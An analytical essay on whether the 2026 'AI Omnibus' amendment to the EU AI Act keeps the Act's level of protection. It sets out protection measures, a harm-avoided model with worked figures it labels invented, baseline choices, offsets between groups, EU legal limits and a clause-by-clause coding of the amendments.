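# Measuring whether a revised AI rulebook still protects as much as before

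## The revised EU AI Act and the promise of unchanged protection

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to take effect in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, days before the largest group of those duties was due to apply, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), officially called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus for short. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others, and this one also amends the EU's aviation and machinery rules. It mainly postpones the duties on high-risk AI, but it also rewrites, trims and in a few places extends what the AI Act requires.

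The lawmakers promised that the changes would not reduce the level of protection, meaning how well the rules prevent harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Governments often say this when they simplify rules. Checking the promise first requires knowing how the AI Act is supposed to protect people.

### How the AI Act works

The Act regulates AI mostly by use. Article 5 bans a handful of uses outright, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The AI Omnibus added two more bans, one on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

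Far more of the text deals with high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the strictest duties short of a ban. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, and the relevant law requires an outside check before the product is sold.

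Suppose a software firm develops a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Annex III covers recruitment, so the program is high-risk. The firm is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. The rules exist to protect the applicant, who is neither provider nor deployer and may never learn which program ranked her.

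The provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, give deployers usable instructions, design for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights duties. The supermarket chain has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it is using the program.

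Before selling the program, the firm must carry out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For a recruitment tool, the provider does this itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an independent body, as the European Union's legislators note in recital 43. AI inside a regulated product goes through the procedure that the product law prescribes, often with a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated.

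The Act leaves details such as the "appropriate" level of accuracy for a program that ranks CVs to *harmonised standards*, which are technical specifications that the European standardisation organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to have met the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may prove compliance in some other way, but then it has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree. If a standard is missing, the duty still applies but is vaguer and more expensive to meet.

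Two further groups of rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The first is the transparency duties in Article 50, which require that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, that deployers disclose deepfakes, and that providers of generative systems mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The second covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

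Member states do most of the enforcement. Each must name at least one *market surveillance authority*, a public body that checks systems already on sale or in use and can demand documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). National bodies that defend fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain a provider's documentation. After the AI Omnibus, they do so through the market surveillance authority.

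The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus widened its exclusive power over systems built on such models. That power now covers systems developed by the same corporate group as the model, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions where a sector already has its own supervisor. So if a large model developer sold the recruitment program itself, the AI Office would normally supervise the developer, while the national authority would still supervise the supermarket chain.

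### Why the EU reopened the law

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. By late 2025 the harmonised standards that these duties depended on were late, and so were many of the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment that they also required. In recital 2 the European Union's legislators blame both delays for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". In recital 40 they add that keeping the original date would have endangered the effective start of the duties and risked significantly higher costs.

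The European Commission also made a broader case for the change. Its *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers about the November 2025 proposals, presents simplification as a way to make European technology companies more competitive, in line with the Draghi report on the EU's weak productivity. The Commission expected its measures on data, AI and cybersecurity together to save businesses up to €5 billion in one-off costs by 2029. It also counted 8,250 additional companies that would gain access to concessions previously reserved for small and medium-sized firms. It offered no matching estimate for protection, only the assurance that citizens' rights would not suffer.

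The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the Commission's call for evidence to 16 September 2025. The Commission published two proposals about nine weeks later, on 19 November. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, a law firm's summary, describes one regulation to amend the AI Act and another to amend the EU's laws on data, privacy and cyber incidents. The AI proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's own finding that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline if it made no such finding. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, preferred fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. They chose the Commission's proposed final deadlines: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex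 III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products of Annex I.

The negotiations were bad-tempered, and one round broke up in late April 2026 after twelve hours. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA blames the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, and the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen. But in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the EPP's co-negotiator, Arba Kokalari, asks for more time and calls on the Council to get serious about overlapping rules. Unless the amendment became law before 2 August, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would legally begin, whether or not the standards were ready.

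The negotiators reached a political deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days ahead of the deadline.

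### The other omnibus

The second proposal of November 2025 has not yet become law. It would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, along with the rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. It also matters to people affected by AI, because the GDPR applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, such as the details in the job applicant's CV.

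The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments refused to change the GDPR's definition of personal data but want clearer legal grounds for training AI on such data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany had wanted, among other things, an assessment of the effects beforehand, and that Parliament expected to agree its own position in February 2027.

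That timetable now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, an article dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports a pause in Parliament's talks after a split within the EPP. The confederation is lobbying for the reform and is the only source for the pause, so the report warrants some caution. Either way, final negotiations between Parliament and Council cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and as of December 2026 nothing in this second omnibus is law.

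The two laws, and the criticisms of them, are easy to confuse. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb complaining that the proposal "massively lowers protections for Europeans". He was criticizing the whole package of November 2025, including its changes to the GDPR, so his remark is not evidence about the AI Omnibus that Parliament and Council adopted eight months later.

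### The promise and the dispute about it

The official promise is in recital 2 of the AI Omnibus, where the European Union's legislators write that consultations had shown a need for further measures to ease and clarify compliance, "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights that the AI Act's provisions "seek to achieve". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

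The wording is more careful than the slogan. It describes the kind of measures that were needed but does not state that the measures in the law are of that kind. It refers to the level of protection that the Act aims at, which may differ from the level people actually have. On a strict reading, the phrase covers only the further measures. Recital 40, which justifies the postponement, cites costs, standards and legal certainty but gives no assurance about protection.

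The legislators also make the promise in more specific forms. They write that shorter registration entries for certain systems will not undermine protection, and that machinery, which moves out of the Act's direct scope, will get its own rules with a consistent level of protection. They made the promise a binding condition in one place, a new paragraph in Article 2. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety law may replace particular duties in the AI Act. The Commission may allow this only where the product law protects at least equally well and the overall level of protection does not fall, so it will have to judge whether the protection is equivalent.

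The European Parliament made a different claim. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the measures as helping companies while keeping "the law's main provisions and risk-based approach". This claim is easier to verify, since anyone can look up whether a provision is still there, but it is also weaker. A law can keep every main provision and still protect fewer people if the provisions start later or nobody enforces them.

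Digital-rights groups reject the promise. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from EDRi, a European network of such groups, describes the AI Omnibus as "weakening the AI Act before key safeguards fully apply". One complaint from the business side is nearly the opposite, that the changes are mostly cosmetic. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a commentary from the law firm Noerr, finds it unclear how a law that mainly postpones things brings companies genuine relief.

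These positions are less opposed than they sound. In the job applicant's case, the old timetable would have required the provider of the ranking program to check it for bias from August 2026. The AI Act now doesn't require that check until December 2027. A critic will count those sixteen months as lost protection. A defender can reply that without standards or a working authority, the duty would have had little practical effect, so the applicant has lost little, and that better-prepared companies may serve later applicants better. Both accept the same dates but disagree about what would have happened if the EU had left the law alone, which they cannot settle by reading the legal text.

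Experience cannot yet show whether the revised Act protects people as well as the original would have done. The high-risk duties have never applied, so there is no record of how well they worked before the change, and there will be no record of how they work after it until the end of 2027 at the earliest. The Commission did little to fill this gap in advance, since it proposed the Digital Omnibus without a comprehensive impact assessment, as *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) points out.

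## What it means for two sets of rules to protect equally

People can agree on every fact about the AI Omnibus and still disagree about whether it lowered the level of protection, because they may mean different things by "protection". *Protection on paper* is what the law requires: which systems it covers, what their providers must do, when those duties start, and what the penalties are. *Protection in practice* is what companies and authorities do about the law, such as whether the provider of a ranking program tests it for bias and whether an inspector ever reads its documentation. *Protection in outcomes* is the harm the rules prevent. The three often change together, but one can change without the others.

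Suppose a law requires providers of recruitment software to test for bias against twenty groups of applicants, without saying how, and a third of them comply. A revision then cuts the list to eight groups, the regulator publishes a free test that takes an afternoon, and nine in ten providers run it. Protection has fallen on paper because the law no longer covers twelve of the groups, but it has arguably risen in practice. We can't tell from the text or the compliance rate how the applicants fared. Fewer are unfairly rejected if the free test catches bias that the providers' own tests missed, but more are if the twelve dropped groups include the one that ranking programs treat worst. If the test reassures employers so much that they start using the software for every vacancy, total harm can grow even though each decision has become fairer.

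A change that looks like a cut in paperwork can also alter behaviour in ways its drafters did not intend. The Commission originally proposed to abolish the registration of systems that fall in a high-risk category but that their providers consider harmless. The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, objected together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They expected the change to tempt providers into claiming the exemption wrongly, because nobody else would see the claim. The final law kept the registration in a shorter form.

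### A simple model of harm avoided

One can put the pieces together in a formula:

Harm avoided per year = exposures × chance of harm × severity × share covered × share complying × effectiveness

In the recruitment case, exposures are the decisions employers make with ranking programs in a year. The chance of harm is how often such a decision would wrong an applicant if there were no rule, and severity is how bad that harm would be. The share covered is the fraction of those decisions that fall under the rule, and the share complying is the fraction of covered decisions for which the provider does what the rule requires. Effectiveness is the share of harm the duty prevents when a provider fulfils it, so a bias test that finds nothing has an effectiveness of zero even if everyone runs it.

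Air pollution regulators in the United States already use a similar calculation. The National Emissions Collaborative, a group that works with the federal Environmental Protection Agency on emissions forecasts, sets it out in *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules*. The calculation multiplies "control efficiency" (how much a device or process change removes), "rule effectiveness" (how far the programme achieves its planned reductions) and "rule penetration" (the share of emissions that comes from facilities under the rule). Subtracting the product from one gives the share of pollution that remains. If a filter removes 90% of a pollutant, the programme achieves 80% of its planned reductions and half the emissions come from regulated plants, the rule removes 36% and leaves 64%. State agencies can lower the estimated reduction if they expect non-compliance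 or if their rule does not apply statewide.

Air regulators can measure chimney emissions, but nobody has comparable figures for AI in recruitment, so every number in the following example is invented. Every harm in the example has a severity of 1.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of harm without the rule | 1% | 1% |
| Share covered | 80% | 70% |
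| Share complying | 60% | 75% |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 50% |
| Harms avoided a year | 2,400 | 2,625 |

Without any rule there would be 10,000 harms a year. The new rule covers fewer decisions than the old one, but providers follow it more often, and it avoids 225 more harms a year. This is the best case for simplification, and it is a reasonable one, but it depends on a large enough rise in compliance. With coverage at 70%, compliance has to exceed about 69% before the new rule protects more than the old one. If simplification raises compliance only from 60% to 65%, the new rule avoids 2,275 harms a year, which is fewer than the old rule avoids.

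The assumption about severity also matters. The old rule avoided 300 harms a year among the decisions the new rule no longer covers. If those harms are on average more than 1.75 times as serious as the rest, the new rule's advantage disappears. Legislators who narrow a rule usually say they have removed the trivial cases, and the total depends on whether they are right.

### The cost of starting later

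Now suppose the new rule starts sixteen months after the old one would have, which is how long the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses. At 2,400 a year, the old rule would have avoided 3,200 harms in that time. The new rule avoids 225 more harms a year than the old one, so it would take about 14 years to make up the difference. If it started in December 2027, it would catch up in early 2042, assuming the EU did not change the law before then.

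Defenders of the delay reply that the duties would have had little effect at first without standards or working authorities. Even the data protection authorities, who worried about the delay, acknowledged objective reasons for it, according to the National Law Review. If only 30% of providers had complied during the sixteen months, the loss falls by half, to 1,600 harms, and recovery takes about 7 years, until early 2035.

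The argument about poor early compliance also depends on providers complying well from the first day of the later start. The postponement may only move the bad early months to a later date. Suppose compliance under the new rule also runs at half its eventual level for the first sixteen months. In that period the new rule avoids 1,750 harms, while the old rule, by then past its own slow start, would have avoided 3,200. The deficit grows from 1,600 to 3,050, and the new rule needs almost 15 years from its start to make it up. The argument is therefore only as strong as the expectation that the extra time will fix the cause of poor early compliance. In recital 40 the European Union's legislators write that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in due time, but a recital cannot compel it to.

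In the model, coverage also reaches its full level immediately, but the AI Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. The European Union's legislators explain in recital 39 that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A ranking program that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the duties for years. The later date gives providers sixteen more months to launch such systems.

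The National Emissions Collaborative has a category for rules whose benefits arrive gradually. For example, a rule on low-emission water heaters brings benefits only as households replace their old heaters, so state agencies must estimate how many years that will take. Companies change software more often than households replace water heaters, so the benefits of an AI rule should arrive sooner. But an AI system loses its exemption only when its design changes significantly, which will give providers a reason to keep their changes small.

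### Choosing a baseline

All these calculations compare the new rule with something, and the choice of that baseline can matter more than anything in the new rule itself. One can take the old law as written, with every provider complying from the original date. One can take the old law as companies and authorities would really have applied it, which requires a guess. Or one can take a world with no such law. The same invented rules then give very different results:

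| Baseline | Old rule, harms avoided a year | New rule, harms avoided a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old law as written (full compliance with both rules) | 4,000 | 3,500 | New rule never catches up |
| Old law as applied, 60% complying | 2,400 | 2,625 | Level after about 14 years |
| Old law as applied, 30% for sixteen months, then 60% | 1,200, then 2,400 | 2,625 | Level after about 7 years |
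| Old law as applied, 30% indefinitely | 1,200 | 2,625 | Level after about 13 months |
| No law | 0 | 2,625 | Better from its first day |

The problem is smaller for a law that has been in force for some years, because inspectors can find out how many companies comply, and the protection people have today is the old law as applied. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so there was no compliance rate to observe, and the rows with 60% and 30% rest on opinion. These duties gave people no protection in July 2026, which makes the absence of a law look like the status quo. Someone can then truthfully say that the postponement took nothing away from anybody, even though it withheld protection that the law had promised for the following week.

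Each baseline has defects. The old law as written is the easiest to establish, but it counts duties in full even though many companies would have ignored them. Comparing the amendment with having no law is barely a test, since any rule that does some good will pass. The old law as applied is the natural baseline for judging whether the amendment will cause more people to suffer harm, but it lets governments benefit from their own delays. If setting up national authorities late lowers the baseline, a government can always neglect to prepare, cut protection, and then claim that nothing was lost because the rule would not have worked anyway.

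The right baseline probably depends on the question being asked. To find out whether the amendment causes harm, we need to compare it with the old law as applied. The old law as written is a closer fit for judging whether the lawmakers kept their word, since recital 2 measures protection by what the AI Act's provisions "seek to achieve". If an assessment doesn't name its baseline, readers can't tell which of these questions it answers.

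### Adding up gains and losses

Even with an agreed baseline, someone has to decide whether the new law must match every duty of the old one or only its total protection. Matching duty by duty is stricter and easier to check. It needs no common unit for privacy, physical injury and lost jobs, and it prevents a legislator from hiding a real loss behind a vague gain elsewhere. But it also makes bad rules permanent, because abolishing a form that has never helped anyone still counts as a loss, and a regulator could never move staff from a useless task to a useful one. Comparing totals avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how much weight each harm gets. The AI Omnibus combines both approaches in Article 2(13), its test for replacing AI Act duties with product-safety law.

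A total also hides who gains and who loses. In the invented example, people whose decisions remain covered suffer 525 fewer harms a year, while people whose decisions are no longer covered suffer 300 more. The net reduction of 225 is correct, but it doesn't describe what happens to either group.

The real law raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a practice the European Union's legislators call a form of violence that particularly affects women. It also delays by sixteen months the high-risk duties that protect job applicants, borrowers and others. One could argue that the package protects people at least as well as before because the abuse the ban prevents is so serious, but a rejected applicant could object that the ban doesn't help her.

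There is a reasonable case for allowing such offsets, even where fundamental rights are at stake. Authorities have limited staff, and refusing every trade-off would mean accepting more total harm so that no group loses any protection. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also allows the legislature to limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The legislators rely on this reasoning to justify the new bans, which restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

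But weighing a particular restriction against its purpose is different from adding up benefits across a population. Each person has a right not to suffer discrimination, and that right would be worth little if the state could withdraw it from one group whenever another group gained more. Those who lose may also be people who were already badly off, such as applicants from a minority too small to affect the total. A gain can compensate for a loss only if the two depend on each other. Parliament and the Council could have banned the image generators without postponing anything, so it is hard to see the ban as compensation for the postponement.

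Offsets are easier to defend when the same people bear the loss and receive the gain. For example, the AI Omnibus's new Article 4a lets many more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems. An applicant ranked by such a system gives up some privacy and may get a fairer ranking. The EDPB and the Supervisor wanted to allow this only where the bias could do sufficiently serious damage. The final text requires, among other things, that the processing be strictly necessary, that other data would not suffice and that the company delete the data afterwards. Even so, the applicant loses privacy whenever a company uses the permission, but gains only if the company then finds the bias and fixes it.

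A lower total is still a fair measure of success for small risks that fall on everyone more or less at random, as many product-safety risks do, because each person can expect to benefit. If we can tell beforehand which group will lose, the total is not enough, and an honest comparison would show each group's result before the total.

### Whether EU law sets a floor

A minimum level of protection would settle some of these disputes, because trade-offs could then be made only above it. EU law seems to offer one. The AI Act and its amendment both rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market. Article 114(3) requires the Commission to take "a high level of protection" as the base for its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers. Parliament and the Council must seek the same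 objective. The legislators repeat the phrase in the first recital of the AI Omnibus and extend it to fundamental rights, which Article 114(3) does not mention.

Courts can use this provision, but it does little to constrain a legislature. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (1997), a case about bank deposit guarantees, the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty did not oblige the legislature to adopt the highest level of protection found in any member state. The judges accepted that some depositors might end up with less protection, because the directive considerably improved the position of depositors overall. The Court therefore put the overall gain ahead of some individuals' losses, though the case concerned savings and not fundamental rights. In *Safety Hi-Tech* (1998), which concerned substances that damage the ozone layer, the Court added that a high level of protection need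 not be the highest that is technically possible. On such complex policy choices, the Court generally intervenes only when the legislature has made a manifest error.

A legislature can lower protection from a very high level to a fairly high one and still satisfy the treaty, because "high" does not mean "as high as before". The phrase is more useful when a duty is unclear, since a court choosing between two plausible readings can cite it in favor of the more protective one.

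The Charter is a stronger basis for a challenge. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down an entire directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's communications data, because it interfered disproportionately with privacy. But that directive itself ordered the intrusion. Someone challenging the AI Omnibus would have to show that the EU violated her rights by waiting sixteen months longer to restrain private companies, which is much harder. The Charter did not require the EU to have these particular duties in 2024, so it probably doesn't fix their starting date either.

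### The moving baseline

Everything so far has assumed that AI itself stays the same. If employers come to make two million decisions a year with ranking programs instead of one million, and nothing else changes, the new rule in the example prevents 5,250 harms instead of 2,625, and the harms it fails to prevent rise from 7,375 to 14,750. It would be correct to say both that the rule protects twice as many people and that twice as many people suffer harm, but the share of harm it prevents is still about 26%. Any statistical test of the level of protection has to allow for this growth in use.

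More capable systems can also make a fixed duty less effective. Human oversight, for example, works only if the person in charge can recognise a bad ranking, which may become harder once the program supplies a fluent and plausible reason for each choice. If effectiveness fell from 50% to 40%, the new rule would avoid 2,100 harms a year, fewer than the 2,400 that the old rule avoided at the outset. But the old rule would also have declined, to 1,920, so the amendment would not be to blame. A fair comparison therefore measures both rules in the same year. Such a comparison can still miss a loss of protection, because a new rule may match the old one year after year while both become inadequate.

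AI models have continued to become more capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models appeared that work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with a score of 130. By the time the EU published the amendment in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162. At 14 points a year, a sixteen-month delay equals about 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later.

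The index measures performance on tests, not harm. A recruitment firm may use an old and cheap model, and a better model may reduce the chance of harm by making fewer mistakes about applicants. The figures therefore show that duties drafted for the systems of 2024 will first apply to rather different ones, but not that protection is declining. The EDPB and the Supervisor cited the rapid evolution of AI when they urged the legislators to keep delays short and to consider keeping some duties, such as those on transparency, on the original timetable. One could also argue the opposite, that standards finished in 2027 will fit that year's systems better than standards rushed out in 2026, but this depends on whether the drafters use the extra time to update the standards or only to finish them.

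Protection can fall without any change in the law. The AI Act of 2024 did not explicitly prohibit sexual image generators, and as these systems spread, the same text left more people exposed to abuse. The European Union's legislators later added a ban, citing technological and social developments since 2024. If they had left Article 5 unchanged, a comparison of the old and new wording would have found no reduction in protection.

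## Comparing the old and new texts clause by clause

Comparing the wording of the old and new texts measures only the protection written into them, but it is the natural place to start. It takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and nobody can estimate how many companies comply with a duty without first knowing whether the duty still exists.

### How the coding works

The first step is to assemble two complete texts, the AI Act as it stood on 26 July 2026 and the version in force a day later, because an amending law contains only the new wording.

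The second step is to align the two texts by content, not by article number. Article 10 used to let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find bias. The legislators moved this rule, with its conditions, to a new Article 4a and extended it to more companies. The extension is the only change, but software that highlights differences will show a deletion in Article 10 and a new Article 4a, so someone who relies on it alone will count one permission lost and another gained.

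The coder then divides the differences into the smallest changes that could affect somebody, and asks six questions about each:

- Who is covered?
- How strict is the duty? (Achieving a result is stricter than making an effort.)
- When does it start?
- Who verifies it?
- What is the penalty?
- What remedy remains for a person who suffers harm?

The reviewer codes each change as stronger, weaker, neutral or uncertain, and gives a reason. A neutral change leaves everyone's duties and rights as they were. A change is uncertain if it may help in one way and hurt in another, or if its effect may depend on a document that the Commission has yet to write. It is worth separating these two cases in the notes, because the second will be resolved once the document is written.

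The six answers can conflict within a single clause, and giving the clause a single mark hides the conflict. The 2024 text of Article 4, for example, required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The new text requires measures to support the development of AI literacy and adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level, so the duty is less strict. But the new Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those, like Article 4, that were missing from the list of finable offences in Article 99(4). A large developer that sells products built on its own model therefore faces a harsher penalty for ignoring a less strict duty.

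Finally, a second person codes the same changes without seeing the first person's answers.

### The AI Omnibus, coded

The table applies the method to the main amendments that EU legislators adopted in July 2026. The bracketed word after each code names the question that determined it.

| Clause | Before | After | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses (Art. 113) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Weaker (start) | Sixteen more months without the duties |
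| High-risk duties, Annex I products (Art. 113) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Weaker (start) | Twelve more months without them |
| Systems already on the market (Art. 111(2)) | Exempt if launched before 2 August 2026, unless the design changes significantly | Exempt if launched before the new start date, on the same condition | Weaker (coverage) | More systems qualify, most of them with no end date |
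| Safety component (Arts. 3(14), 6(1a)–(1c)) | Fulfils a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails | A safety function must now be the intended purpose; purely comfort or efficiency functions do not count | Weaker (coverage) | Fewer systems are high-risk, though dangerous failures still count |
| AI literacy (Art. 4) | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Support its development | Weaker (strictness) | The effort remains but the target is gone |
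| Paperwork for smaller firms (Arts. 11, 17, 63) | Short documentation form for small and medium-sized firms; simpler quality management for the very smallest | Short form also for small mid-caps; simpler quality management for all independent small and medium-sized firms | Uncertain (strictness) | Depends on the form and guidelines the Commission writes |
| Fines for small mid-caps (Art. 99(6a)) | A fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower, except for banned practices | Weaker (penalty) | Much lower maximum |
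| Sensitive data for finding bias (Art. 4a) | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers, and companies with other AI systems and models | Uncertain (coverage) | Less privacy, perhaps less discrimination |
| Sexual images without consent; child sexual abuse material (Art. 5) | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stronger (coverage) | New prohibition with the Act's highest fines |
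| AI Office (Arts. 75–75d) | Supervises systems built by the provider of the underlying model | Also systems from the same corporate group and AI in very large platforms, with detailed powers | Stronger (verification) | One supervisor with inspections and daily penalties, if it has the staff |
| Help from the original provider (Arts. 25, 99(4)) | General duty to assist a company that turns a system into a high-risk one | Lists what to hand over and adds a fine | Stronger (strictness) | Clearer and enforceable |
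| Fundamental-rights bodies (Art. 77) | Request documents under their own power | Request them from the market surveillance authority | Uncertain (verification) | An extra step, but the authority must respond without undue delay |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Complements the data protection assessment | May refer to it or copy parts of it | Neutral | Same required content |
| Testing in real conditions (Arts. 60, 60a) | Annex III systems | Also systems in Annex I products | Uncertain (coverage) | More people meet unfinished systems, which may then be safer when sold |
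| Marking of AI-generated content (Art. 50(2)) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market | Weaker (start) | Four months lost, now over |

A complete coding would add rows for the move of machinery to separate rules, the shorter registration entries and the now voluntary template for monitoring plans. Of the fifteen changes coded here, seven weaken protection, three strengthen it, four have an uncertain effect and one is neutral. That count is a poor summary because it gives equal weight to the first row, which postpones nearly every duty of a recruitment software provider, and the last, which removed four months of labels.

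The revision extends the 2024 exemption for existing systems, though the table can make this look like a simple update. The old text set a single cut-off, 2 August 2026, for all high-risk systems. The new text uses the date on which the high-risk duties start, which for AI in Annex I products is 2 August 2028. For a lift or a medical device, the duties therefore start one year later than before, but providers have two more years to launch an exempt system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, as under the old text, even if the system is otherwise exempt.

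The exemption also affects remedies, although no amendment mentions them. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly affects them. Article 111(2) exempts the operators of existing systems from the whole regulation apart from the bans. On its face, that includes Article 86, so a job applicant ranked by a program launched in November 2027 may never get an explanation under the AI Act. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027, because the legislators postponed the rule that determines which systems are high-risk but did not postpone Article 86.

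A lift illustrates the new definition of a safety component. A program that sends cars to the busiest floors to shorten waiting times serves convenience, so it is not a safety component. A program that detects a person in the doorway is one, because its purpose is to prevent injury. If a fault in the scheduling program could make the car move with its doors open, Article 6(1b) still covers that program, whatever purpose the provider states. The amendment therefore removes less than its list of exclusions suggests. It remains unclear who will notice such a fault, since the provider makes the first classification itself.

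The revision lowers some maximum fines for small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have outgrown the category of small and medium-sized firms. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty used to be the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so €15 million. It is now the lower of the two, €3 million. The maximum for a banned practice is still €35 million.

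The new bans are narrower than the headline suggests. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. Even so, the bans are easy to code as stronger.

The AI Office's powers are harder to judge. It can now enter business premises, order companies to explain their systems, make their promises legally binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But national authorities lose jurisdiction over the providers concerned. They can ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to say whether it will. The AI Office's power to fine expires after five years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules from October 2026 would restart that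 period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts them, the protection in this row will become a little stronger without any change to the AI Act.

### How critics and defenders code the same clauses

The most detailed critical reading is EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others. Written in June, when the final text was known, it urges Parliament to reject that text. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), written four months earlier for Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO), assesses the Commission's proposal and tries to separate administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. The law's recitals give the official view.

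| Clause | EDRi and allies | Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, on the proposal | The legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | Weaker: people go without safeguards for longer | Uncertain: may suit real readiness but complicates planning | Justified: standards and authorities were late |
| AI literacy | Weaker: less direct and enforceable | Weaker if companies then neglect training | Better suited to different kinds of company |
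| Sensitive data | Weaker: makes its use normal | Uncertain: companies get more discretion, so supervision matters more | Stronger: protects people from discrimination |
| Reliefs for smaller firms | Weaker: a company's size is a bad proxy for risk | Lists them as support for small business | Neutral: the level of protection stays the same |
| New bans | Real harms, but too broad a ban and the wrong procedure | Not in the proposal | Stronger |

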